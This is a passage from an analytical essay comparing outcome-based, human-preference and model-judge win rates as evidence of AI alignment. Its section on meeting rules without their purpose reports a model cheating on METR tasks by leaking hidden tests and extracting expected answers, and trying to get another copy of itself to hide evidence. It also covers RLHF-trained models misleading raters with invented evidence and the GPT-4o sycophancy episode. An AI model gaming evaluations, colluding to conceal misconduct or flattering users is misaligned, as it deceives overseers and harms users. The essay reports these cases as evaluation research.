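By design, these tests did not check what appeared on the screen. A game could calculate every hit correctly while the camera pointed at a wall. Players would notice the camera immediately, but they might not notice an attack that did 190 points of damage when the specification required 200. A disagreement between the tests and the votes could therefore come from something the tests couldn't detect or from something the players overlooked.

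Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents checked their work. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never display the game, while the two GPT agents spent about 90% of theirs on full builds and live browser tests. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. GLM-5.3 spent almost the same share as Kimi K3 on checks without a display, yet players preferred its games to Kimi K3's. With only four agents and several different sets of supporting software, many other explanations would fit as well.

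They also observe that the agents are more than 40 points apart in human preference but less than 15 points apart in the functional tests, and conclude that differences grow as a measure gets closer to the player. The different scales make this hard to judge, because an agent that scored five points more on every game would win 100% of paired comparisons. A fairer test would use the functional scores to pick a winner on each game and compare the resulting win rate with the players' votes.

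Another weakness of the averages is that each agent completed a different subset of the tasks. The votes avoid this problem by comparing games built for the same task. But Bai and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and give neither the number of votes nor a margin of error for the preference scores. They treat generation success (whether an agent produced a playable game at all) separately and publish no figures for it. An agent that often failed to finish could therefore still do well on both reported measures.

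### Passing the tests and passing review

A win rate doesn't show whether either result was good enough, so comparing test results with people's decisions to accept or reject a result is also useful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for code in a March 2026 study. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem.

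METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models might do better.

The five agents attempted 95 problems each, and about 56% of their changes passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged only about 21%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, so the two could disagree only on changes that passed. They therefore disagreed on 34.9% of all changes, which is the difference between the two rates. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a good change on only one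 of the 27 problems these covered.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' merge rates by this baseline, so an agent with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap between the agents' test pass rates and their merge rates was 24.2 percentage points.

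The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. Its rough 95% interval is 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap about 18 points at the lower end and 30 at the upper end. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large across the range. Reviewers might also have recognised some of the human changes, because those changes were already part of the projects.

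Style explains part of the gap, since maintainers rejected some working changes for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking code elsewhere or not fixing the problem. METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable. Counting every change rated above 80% as a success gave similar results, so small finishing touches do not explain the whole gap.

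The reviewers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, although they knew the changes had passed a test-based grader. They ignored missing tests, which helped the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

The maintainers decided only whether to accept or reject changes, so their decisions don't give a human preference win rate. A maintainer who rejects two changes may still think one is much better. The 24-point gap also doesn't mean that a win rate between two agents would be wrong by 24 points. If maintainers rejected the same share of each agent's passing changes, the agent that did better in the tests would remain ahead.

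The rejections were uneven across the models, however. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so a pass-or-fail rule would rate the three about equal. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Maintainers comparing the models' changes side by side would probably have preferred the Claude models more often than the similar pass rates imply.

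### When a reward stands in for a person

Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from choices between short clips of its own behaviour, often compute the preferences from a reward instead of using human judgement. In an influential version that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person compares two clips, a neural network learns a reward function that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains to maximise that reward.

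Collecting thousands of human choices takes a long time, so researchers often test methods that learn from such choices with a simulated person. This is a program that picks whichever clip earned more reward under the test environment's existing reward function. The resulting labels are called preferences, but they come from a fixed comparison rule, so a win rate calculated from them would be an outcome win rate.

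Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, objected that real people are not this consistent. They built simulated teachers that start from the true reward but depart from it in different ways. One chooses at random, with odds from the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip's total reward, multiplied by a constant β, replaces a system's strength in the formula, so a larger β makes the teacher more reliable. If β is 1 and clip X earned one point more than clip Y, the teacher chooses X about 73% of the time. The other teachers each have a single flaw or habit.

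| Simulated teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Skip | Declines to judge if neither clip earned enough |

Random mistakes by a teacher pull the win rate towards 50%. If A has the higher true reward on 80% of pairs, a teacher that reverses 10% of its choices at random will choose A on 74% (90% of 80, plus 10% of 20). With enough pairs, A still comes out ahead.

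A myopic teacher makes errors that depend on how an agent behaves. In *B-Pref*, this teacher counts each step for 10% less than the step after it. Suppose clip X earns 10 points on the first of three steps and nothing afterwards, and clip Y earns 9 points on the last step and nothing before it. X has the higher total, but the teacher values it at 8.1 points and chooses Y. An agent that always earned its points late could therefore beat a better agent on every pair.

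Lee and colleagues trained agents with two methods. Under both, the agents learned fairly well from teachers whose labels were always correct, but they often did badly when a teacher could give wrong labels. In one of the harder tasks, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner.

These experiments don't show how often people would agree with the reward, because no person judged the clips. The experiments also use the true reward to score the trained agents. A high score means the learning method recovered the reward from the labels, but people might still dislike how the agent walks.

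### Do people add up the reward?

The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this against another possibility, which is that people prefer the clip with less regret. Regret measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

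$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[R + V(\text{end})\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward earned during the clip, and *V* is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from a given position.

For example, a robot might lose one point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Two clips of the robot each begin five steps from the goal and last two steps. In one it walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away.

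| | Walks towards the goal | Walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Steps from the goal at the end | 3 | 7 |
| Best reward still available | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The total rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will choose the clip of the robot that walks towards the goal.

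The two models can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape loses points within the clips, so the total reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

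To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game. A van moves around a grid, earning $50 if it reaches its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. Each move also costs a small amount that depends on the road surface, adjusted for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

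Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically assigns a probability of about 57% to the option a person chose, compared with about 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. The difference is modest, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

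A separate test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. They were evidently considering where the van ended up as well as the reward it collected on the way.

The participants had learned exactly what each event was worth and that the aim was to make money. Knox and colleagues also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. Even so, the total reward described their choices poorly. People with their own priorities might have departed from the rewards even further.

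The choice of model matters less when people judge complete runs. If both runs start in the same place, continue until the task ends, and involve no chance, there is no future reward left to consider, and the two models make identical predictions. Most of the outcome rules described earlier compare complete runs. The choice therefore matters most when people see only a clip, or when they judge an agent that has stopped halfway.

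The models also differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose one agent spends a customer's money on a lottery ticket and wins, while another keeps the money safe. A rule that compares final balances counts the first agent as the winner. Under the regret model, people would prefer the second agent because it made the sounder decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and on how the evaluator presents the choice.

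Even a perfect match with people's choices between clips may not determine the aim of a task. Suppose a learned reward function gives the robot in the example +1 for each step instead of −1. Every two-step clip then earns 2 points instead of −2, so the usual model predicts the same choices. But an agent trained on the original reward will try to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, while one trained on the learned reward will avoid the goal for as long as it can, because each extra step earns another point.

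### When the measures agree and when they part

Human preferences and rule-based scores are most likely to agree on the winner when one system is much better than the other. In the study by Atreya and colleagues, preferences conflicted with scores in 11% of comparisons. If that share were the same for every pair of policies, any policy that evaluators preferred more than 61% of the time would also have won on the scores. But the share probably varies, and it may be highest for policies close in ability, where the ranking is already least certain.

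People may strongly prefer one of two systems that tie under a rule, as players preferred Astra's games to Kimi K3's. The tie means the systems are equal in what the rule measures, so it is weak evidence that users won't care which one they get.

A larger sample doesn't close the gap between the two win rates if the gap always favours the same agent. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, people prefer the better-looking game although the other game won on the tests, and the better-looking game always comes from the same agent. The two win rates will differ by 10 points over 100 pairs and by about the same over 10,000.

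A persistent gap between the two measures doesn't show which is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but the reasons people give for their judgements can help. METR's maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because the code was poorly written, and others because the original problem was still there. The tests were right that the code in the first group worked, though they didn't measure how well it was written, but they were wrong about the second group.

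## How well each win rate indicates alignment

A win rate can be calculated correctly and still be poor evidence of alignment quality. It would have to pass three tests to be a valid indicator.

| Test | What it requires of a win rate |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The verdicts depend on everything that matters about the behaviour, and on little else |
| Resistance to optimisation | The win rate stays informative after developers train systems to raise it, or use it to choose between them |
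| Prediction | Systems that win in the test also behave better outside it, including on longer or riskier tasks and when nobody is watching |

A measure can become less useful when developers optimise for it. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead in score over the typical version comes from higher quality. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter does.

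Training a model on a measure explores more possible behaviours than using the measure to choose between finished versions. It can find errors that were rare until they were rewarded, so a measure that was accurate when a developer adopted it may mislead later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

### Meeting a rule without its purpose

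An agent can satisfy a comparison rule's conditions without serving the rule's purpose. For example, if a rule counts a complaint as resolved once its status is "closed", an agent that closes complaints unread will beat one that answers them slowly.

Even carefully built tests can have gaps like this. SWE-bench Pro is a set of coding tasks from real software projects. A solution succeeds if it passes new tests for the requested feature and doesn't break anything that worked before. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

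An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most faults were of four kinds.

| Fault | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The tests insist on details of the code that the instructions don't mention | Working solutions fail |
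| The instructions omit requirements that hidden tests enforce | Solutions that do what was asked fail |
| The tests check too little of the feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| The instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow them fail |

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect incomplete work or lucky matches with requirements the model couldn't have inferred. The 30% estimate could also be too low, because the reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

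Broken tasks can reverse a paired comparison if they favour one agent. Suppose A wins 20 of 70 sound tasks, B wins 10 and the other 40 are ties, so A's win rate is 57.1%. On 30 broken tasks, B wins 15 because its coding habits happen to match the hidden requirements, and the other 15 are ties. Over all 100 tasks, A's win rate is 47.5%.

Agents may also look for gaps in a rule. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds half the time. On some tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that showed the expected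 answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They are not win rates, but a win rate also depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Agent B never cheats and solves 60, including 10 of the 30 on which A cheated. With ties counted as half a win, A's win rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if the evaluator drops the tasks on which A cheated, and 45% if cheating counts as failure.

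None of these percentages is a good measure of A's conduct. Under the first, cheating helps A win. Even under the last, an agent that steals the answer gets the same score as one that tries honestly and fails, although most people would trust the honest agent far more. That rule also counts cheating as a success if nobody detects it.

Detection matters more when an evaluator wants to predict behaviour outside the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such conduct was easy to see, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a rule penalises cheating, a rising win rate could therefore mean that models have become more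 honest or that they hide their cheating better.

METR also thinks instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one set-up may not apply to another. A rate can also be a poor predictor without any cheating, as when METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

### Why a written rule can still help

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its reviewers could read the instructions, tests and reference solutions. An evaluator can then drop the broken tasks and rescore the stored results. Similarly, METR produced all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. Votes are harder to correct, because if raters overlooked a false claim, the evaluator has to discard their votes or ask people to judge the outputs again.

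A rule can also check facts that raters can't see. For example, a script could detect when an agent tidied a spreadsheet but also uploaded a copy to a public folder, and it would apply the same check to every run.

These advantages depend on someone noticing what the rule is missing. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, and has now withdrawn that recommendation too. The checking takes a lot of work, since having five engineers review each of 286 tasks means 1,430 reviews. It also requires judgement. The engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken, and the two groups' descriptions of the faults overlapped in only 74% of cases.

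### Wrong answers that people approve

People can respond to anything they notice, including things nobody thought to put in a rule, but they also respond to qualities that shouldn't count. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Training can strengthen these qualities. In one study the paper describes, a model trained on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, gave longer answers of lower quality.

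Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a language model's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF applies the method that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of behaviour to a model's answers. People judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

In the first task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

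| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

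The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three experiments. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

The raters judged one output at a time, but their approvals can be converted into a win rate by counting an approved program as beating a rejected one and two programs with the same verdict as a tie. A 14.3-point lead in approval then gives the trained model a win rate of about 57% over the untrained one. If correctness decided the winner instead, the win rate would be close to 50%.

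The programming experiment also shows that a fixed rule can be too narrow. Its reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests for the problem, and the model learned to pass them without writing correct programs more often. People then missed many of the errors that those two tests had missed. The full set of tests, which is also a fixed rule but averages 34 tests per problem, caught them.

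The training results are disputed, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the code may explain much of the evidence. When they made the set-up of one experiment more realistic, training raised accuracy above 70%, and reward no longer rose without a gain in accuracy. In another run, they kept the original's truncated text but made their other changes, including a switch to Llama 3.1, a newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading gains in reward still disappeared.

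This seriously challenges the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it casts less doubt on the finding about raters, who did approve more of the wrong outputs, whatever had gone wrong in the training. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so neither study shows how often current models mislead people.

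### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A problem with approval also occurred in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model try too hard to please users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

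The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In that assessment, OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new version, and most evaluations on stored questions also looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision wrong.

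The update exposed weaknesses on all three tests. OpenAI's release evaluations didn't test for sycophancy. Users' approval had influenced both training and the decision to release, so it was no longer an independent check, and it poorly predicted later experience. In its first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

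But people also gave the only warnings. The expert testers sensed a fault that no evaluation tested for, and feedback after release helped OpenAI recognise it within days. A comparison rule would have caught the sycophancy only if whoever wrote it had already thought of that fault. Human judgement had the same advantage in a less serious case in the study by Atreya and colleagues, where a robot kept grabbing at a cup after finishing its task.

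OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of such concerns even when user tests look good. That makes sense if a few experts have examined something that many quick votes can't reveal. It also gives those experts considerable power, and their tastes may differ from users'. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit every preference.

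### Better judgements from raters

Giving raters more time is one way to reduce their errors. In the question-answering task used by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, which revealed the errors of hurried raters. Experience was less effective on its own. The programming raters all knew Python and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

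Evaluators can also adjust for style after the vote, as Arena does for length and formatting. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and β is the estimated effect of that difference on voters. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes, and its extra length contributes 0.3 to the exponent. Without that contribution, A would win about 52.6%.

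Adjusting for length or formatting makes it harder to gain votes by padding answers, but it can also remove a real advantage. Some questions need long answers, and a model that gives them may be better. The adjustment also can't detect false statements, so a short, plain answer containing an invented statistic would keep its votes.

### Helpfulness and safety scored separately

A single vote doesn't show whether an answer won because it was safe or despite being dangerous. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) report separate win rates for preference and safety in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. Their main aim is to test a training method that protects a model against poor worst-case results. They compare each model's responses with those of eight opponents in three ways.

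| Win rate | When a response wins |
|---|---|
| Preference | A judge model prefers it |
| Safety | A second model rates it as less harmful |
| Combined | It is both preferred and safer |

The combined rate cannot be calculated from the other two. Suppose the judge prefers A's response in 60% of pairs, and A's response is safer in 60%. A's response could be both preferred and safer in as few as 20% of pairs or as many as 60%.

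One set of 100 prompts covers cases where the dataset's preference label conflicts with its safety label. In an invented example, a user asks about combining sleeping pills. One answer gives exact doses, while the other explains the danger and suggests asking a pharmacist. Someone judging only helpfulness might choose the first.

On these prompts, the models trained against several sampled opponents at a time had very similar preference win rates. Their safety and combined win rates differed more, and were higher for the models trained to guard against poor results. An evaluator who looked only at preference would have missed most of that difference.

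Horwitz and colleagues also averaged each model's combined win rate over the worst eighth of the conflict prompts. The best protected model reached 40.3%, compared with 33.8% for a similar model without the protection. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of about nine points, which is larger than the 6.5-point gap between them, although the researchers call their results unambiguous.

All the win rates are based on scores from learned models. The preference judge was trained on safety labels as well as preferences, so its scores probably reflect safety to some extent. It also supplied preferences during the evaluated models' training, so a high preference win rate may partly reflect how well a model was fitted to that judge. The safety scores are more independent because the model that produced them was not used in that training.

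The conflict labels describe the pairs of responses already in the dataset, but the tested models wrote new ones, so a model doesn't always have to choose between helpfulness and safety on these prompts. On the sleeping-pill question, for example, a new answer could explain the risk clearly, suggest a safe alternative and also be the more helpful answer.

### Arena rankings as a gold standard

Researchers sometimes use Arena rankings to validate other measures of alignment. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) uses them as the "gold standard" for its benchmark, AlignEval, which scores a language model on how well it judges other models' answers, without examining the model's own answers. This works if models that are better at recognising preferred answers are also better at writing them.

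Liu and colleagues found strong evidence of that link. They had GPT-4o judge 15 models' answers to a set of difficult questions, then tested how well each model could predict GPT-4o's choices. They excluded about half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Ranking the models by their answers and by their predictions gave a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. In a separate test with 23 models, they combined AlignEval with IFEval, which tests instruction following without a model judge. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's.

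Whether Arena is a suitable standard depends on what "alignment" means. Liu and colleagues define it in a footnote as the general ability to follow instructions and give "helpful, high-quality responses". Votes from a wide range of users are reasonable evidence of that ability. But their abstract also says that alignment requires models to be honest and safe, and Arena rankings don't score either separately. A model could rank highly because its answers are useful in most conversations, even if it sometimes deceives users without their noticing.

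A ranking could correlate strongly with Arena even if both missed the same kinds of misconduct, because more capable models tend to write better answers and judge answers more accurately. A model that predicts votes well also doesn't necessarily act in people's interests, since it could use its knowledge of their preferences to flatter them rather than help them.

Using Arena still makes practical sense because an automatic benchmark needs an outside standard, and Liu and colleagues describe Arena as arguably the only one with human evaluations of a wide range of language models. Arena is an appropriate test of whether a benchmark predicts which models people will choose. To test claims about honesty or unauthorised actions, evaluators need records of that behaviour, which Arena now collects in a separate Alignment Index.

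### Preferences and values

Judging alignment by people's choices also faces a philosophical objection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences do not adequately represent human values. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but leaves out much of what the person values and why. For example, two people may vote against the same answer, one because it was dishonest and the other because it was dull.

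They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A novelist might receive two reviews of a manuscript, one more honest and the other kinder, and be unable to say which is better. If the reviews were equal, correcting a typing error in the kinder one should make it better than the other. But the novelist may still be unable to choose, which would mean the reviews weren't equal. An evaluator who records a tie and gives each review half a win still treats them as equal.

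Preferences can also conflict with interests. A patient may want an antibiotic that won't help, and a doctor who refuses to prescribe it may be doing the job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in how a system behaves should help negotiate those standards. Zhang and Ranganath's proof that preference data lead to some form of win rate takes the preferences as given, so it doesn't rebut this objection.

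On this view, an outcome rule could sometimes be better evidence of alignment than a vote. A script can check a standard such as "don't share a customer's data without permission", but many standards are harder to write as rules. For example, a script can check whether an assistant disclosed a risk, but less easily whether it explained the risk so that the person understood.

Defenders of preferences can reply that somebody has to decide what the standards should be. If designers decide without asking people, they may impose their own values and call them everyone's interests. Defenders may also say that we should go by what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think, rather than by their quick choices. On that view, the GPT-4o update doesn't count against preferences as such, because many users might have rejected the flattery if they had understood its effects.

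This is a good reason to keep asking people, but it doesn't make an ordinary vote authoritative. Nobody can observe what a fully informed person would choose, so evaluators can only approximate it by giving raters more time and information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal also relies on people's judgement, since the people affected have to agree on the standards. Both sides can therefore treat votes as evidence about what people have reason to want, though they still disagree about whether that depends only on informed preferences.

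An evaluator could also ask people how assistants should behave in general. The airline customer may well prefer the agent that found a loophole for her, but she might say no if asked whether booking assistants in general should look for ways around an airline's rules.

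## Reporting one win rate under the other's name

The phrase "preference win rate" doesn't specify who or what made the choices, so the same number can mean one thing in a table of results and another in the sentence that quotes it. Three substitutions cause most of this confusion.

| What the evaluator measured | What the report calls it | The false inference |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome win rate | Human approval | A finished first on 70% of tasks, so most users would choose A |
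| Model-judged win rate | Human preference | The judge picked A's answer in 60% of comparisons, so people would too |
| Human preference win rate | Correctness or safety | People chose A's answers more often, so A makes fewer mistakes and does less harm |

Each conclusion could turn out to be true, but it needs evidence that the win rate doesn't supply.

### Outcomes read as approval

Diaz writes that win rates calculated offline from stored logs are "comparable with arena-style win rates", and that this avoids the need to calibrate one metric against another. Their formats are comparable, so an analyst could put both sets of results through the same Bradley–Terry software, as long as both treat ties the same way.

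The larger problem is that a rule decides the winner in one case and people decide it in the other. Suppose agent A finishes before agent B on 70% of tasks because it never stops to confirm anything, but people who watch both agents prefer A on only 40%. Both figures use the same scale and formula, but A wins by the first and B by the second, so reporting one under the other's name would mislead readers about which agent won.

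To support a stronger claim, Diaz would need to collect people's verdicts on the same pairs of runs and show that the two win rates match across a range of agents and tasks. He also describes two advantages of offline comparison. Evaluators can compare many systems in exactly the same situation, while a user can usually compare only two, and no user has to try an unsafe prototype. Both advantages remain if the evaluator calls the result an outcome win rate.

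### Preference read as correctness

GDPval shows why even careful human comparisons aren't a test of correctness. The experts Patwardhan and colleagues recruited had to justify their choices, and each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than a typical vote on a public website.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, including following instructions and doing calculations correctly. Someone who mainly needed correct spreadsheet totals could choose the wrong model from the overall figure.

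Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to check its work, especially the layout of its files. The prompt eliminated black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect better content, because the prompt also asked for checks on correctness, but we can't tell how much from the win rate alone.

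Human preference is even weaker evidence of safety when raters can't see the harm, as when an agent quietly uploads a private file.

### Model judges

Most mislabelled win rates probably come from model judges. A model's verdict has the same form as a person's vote (A, B or a tie), costs far less, and often appears in a paper about human preferences. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model judging as a cornerstone of how developers evaluate AI systems.

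Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) were fairly careful about this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, an early and influential paper. It introduced DPO, a way to train a language model directly on preference labels without first training a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to calculate most of their win rates and checked its judgements against people's on summaries of Reddit posts.

The study compared three systems with the same opponent, a model run at temperature zero and trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. One prompt had GPT-4 judge only which summary covered the important points better, and a second had it also judge which was more concise.

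| | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate from people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
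| Agreement between people | 65% | – | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for human judges because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 gave all three systems a lower win rate than people did, under both prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 ranked DPO below its opponent, while people ranked DPO higher.

The DPO column also shows that closer item agreement does not guarantee a closer win rate. The simple prompt matched human judgements slightly more often than the concise one (70% against 67%), but its errors were more one-sided, so its win rate was 11 points from the human win rate, while the concise prompt's was 4 points away.

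Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those from human judges. That was sensible, but they used the same human responses to select the prompt and to validate it, so the match may look better than it would on new data. The check also covered only one judge and one task in 2023, so it isn't evidence that a current model can replace human judges in evaluating legal advice or software.

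GDPval offers a later check on much harder work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to compare pieces of work as an expert would. Their appendix reports 65.7% agreement between the grader and experts, compared with 70.8% between experts.

These figures differ slightly from item agreement because a grader gets half credit for declaring a tie when the expert picks a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the model's work wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if the professional's work wins. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the grader's score and the expert's, averaged over the comparisons.

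A grader could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the five-point gap may understate how far the GDPval grader is from the best achievable score. Suppose 82% of experts prefer the same piece of work in each comparison. Two experts chosen at random would agree about 70% of the time, while a grader that always gave the majority's choice would agree with a random expert 82% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, so the GDPval grader is about 16 points above chance and the experts are about 21 points above it.

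Agreement between the grader and the experts was highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate also makes agreement easy to achieve. If experts choose the professional's work in 85% of comparisons and there are no ties, a grader can agree with them 85% of the time by always choosing the professional's work.

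The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. The researchers kept its judgements out of the headline results.

### GDPval and GDPval-AA

People may judge one measure by the reputation of another with a similar name. GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's public tasks but not its experts.

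| | GDPval's headline results | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Experts in the relevant occupation | A judge panel |
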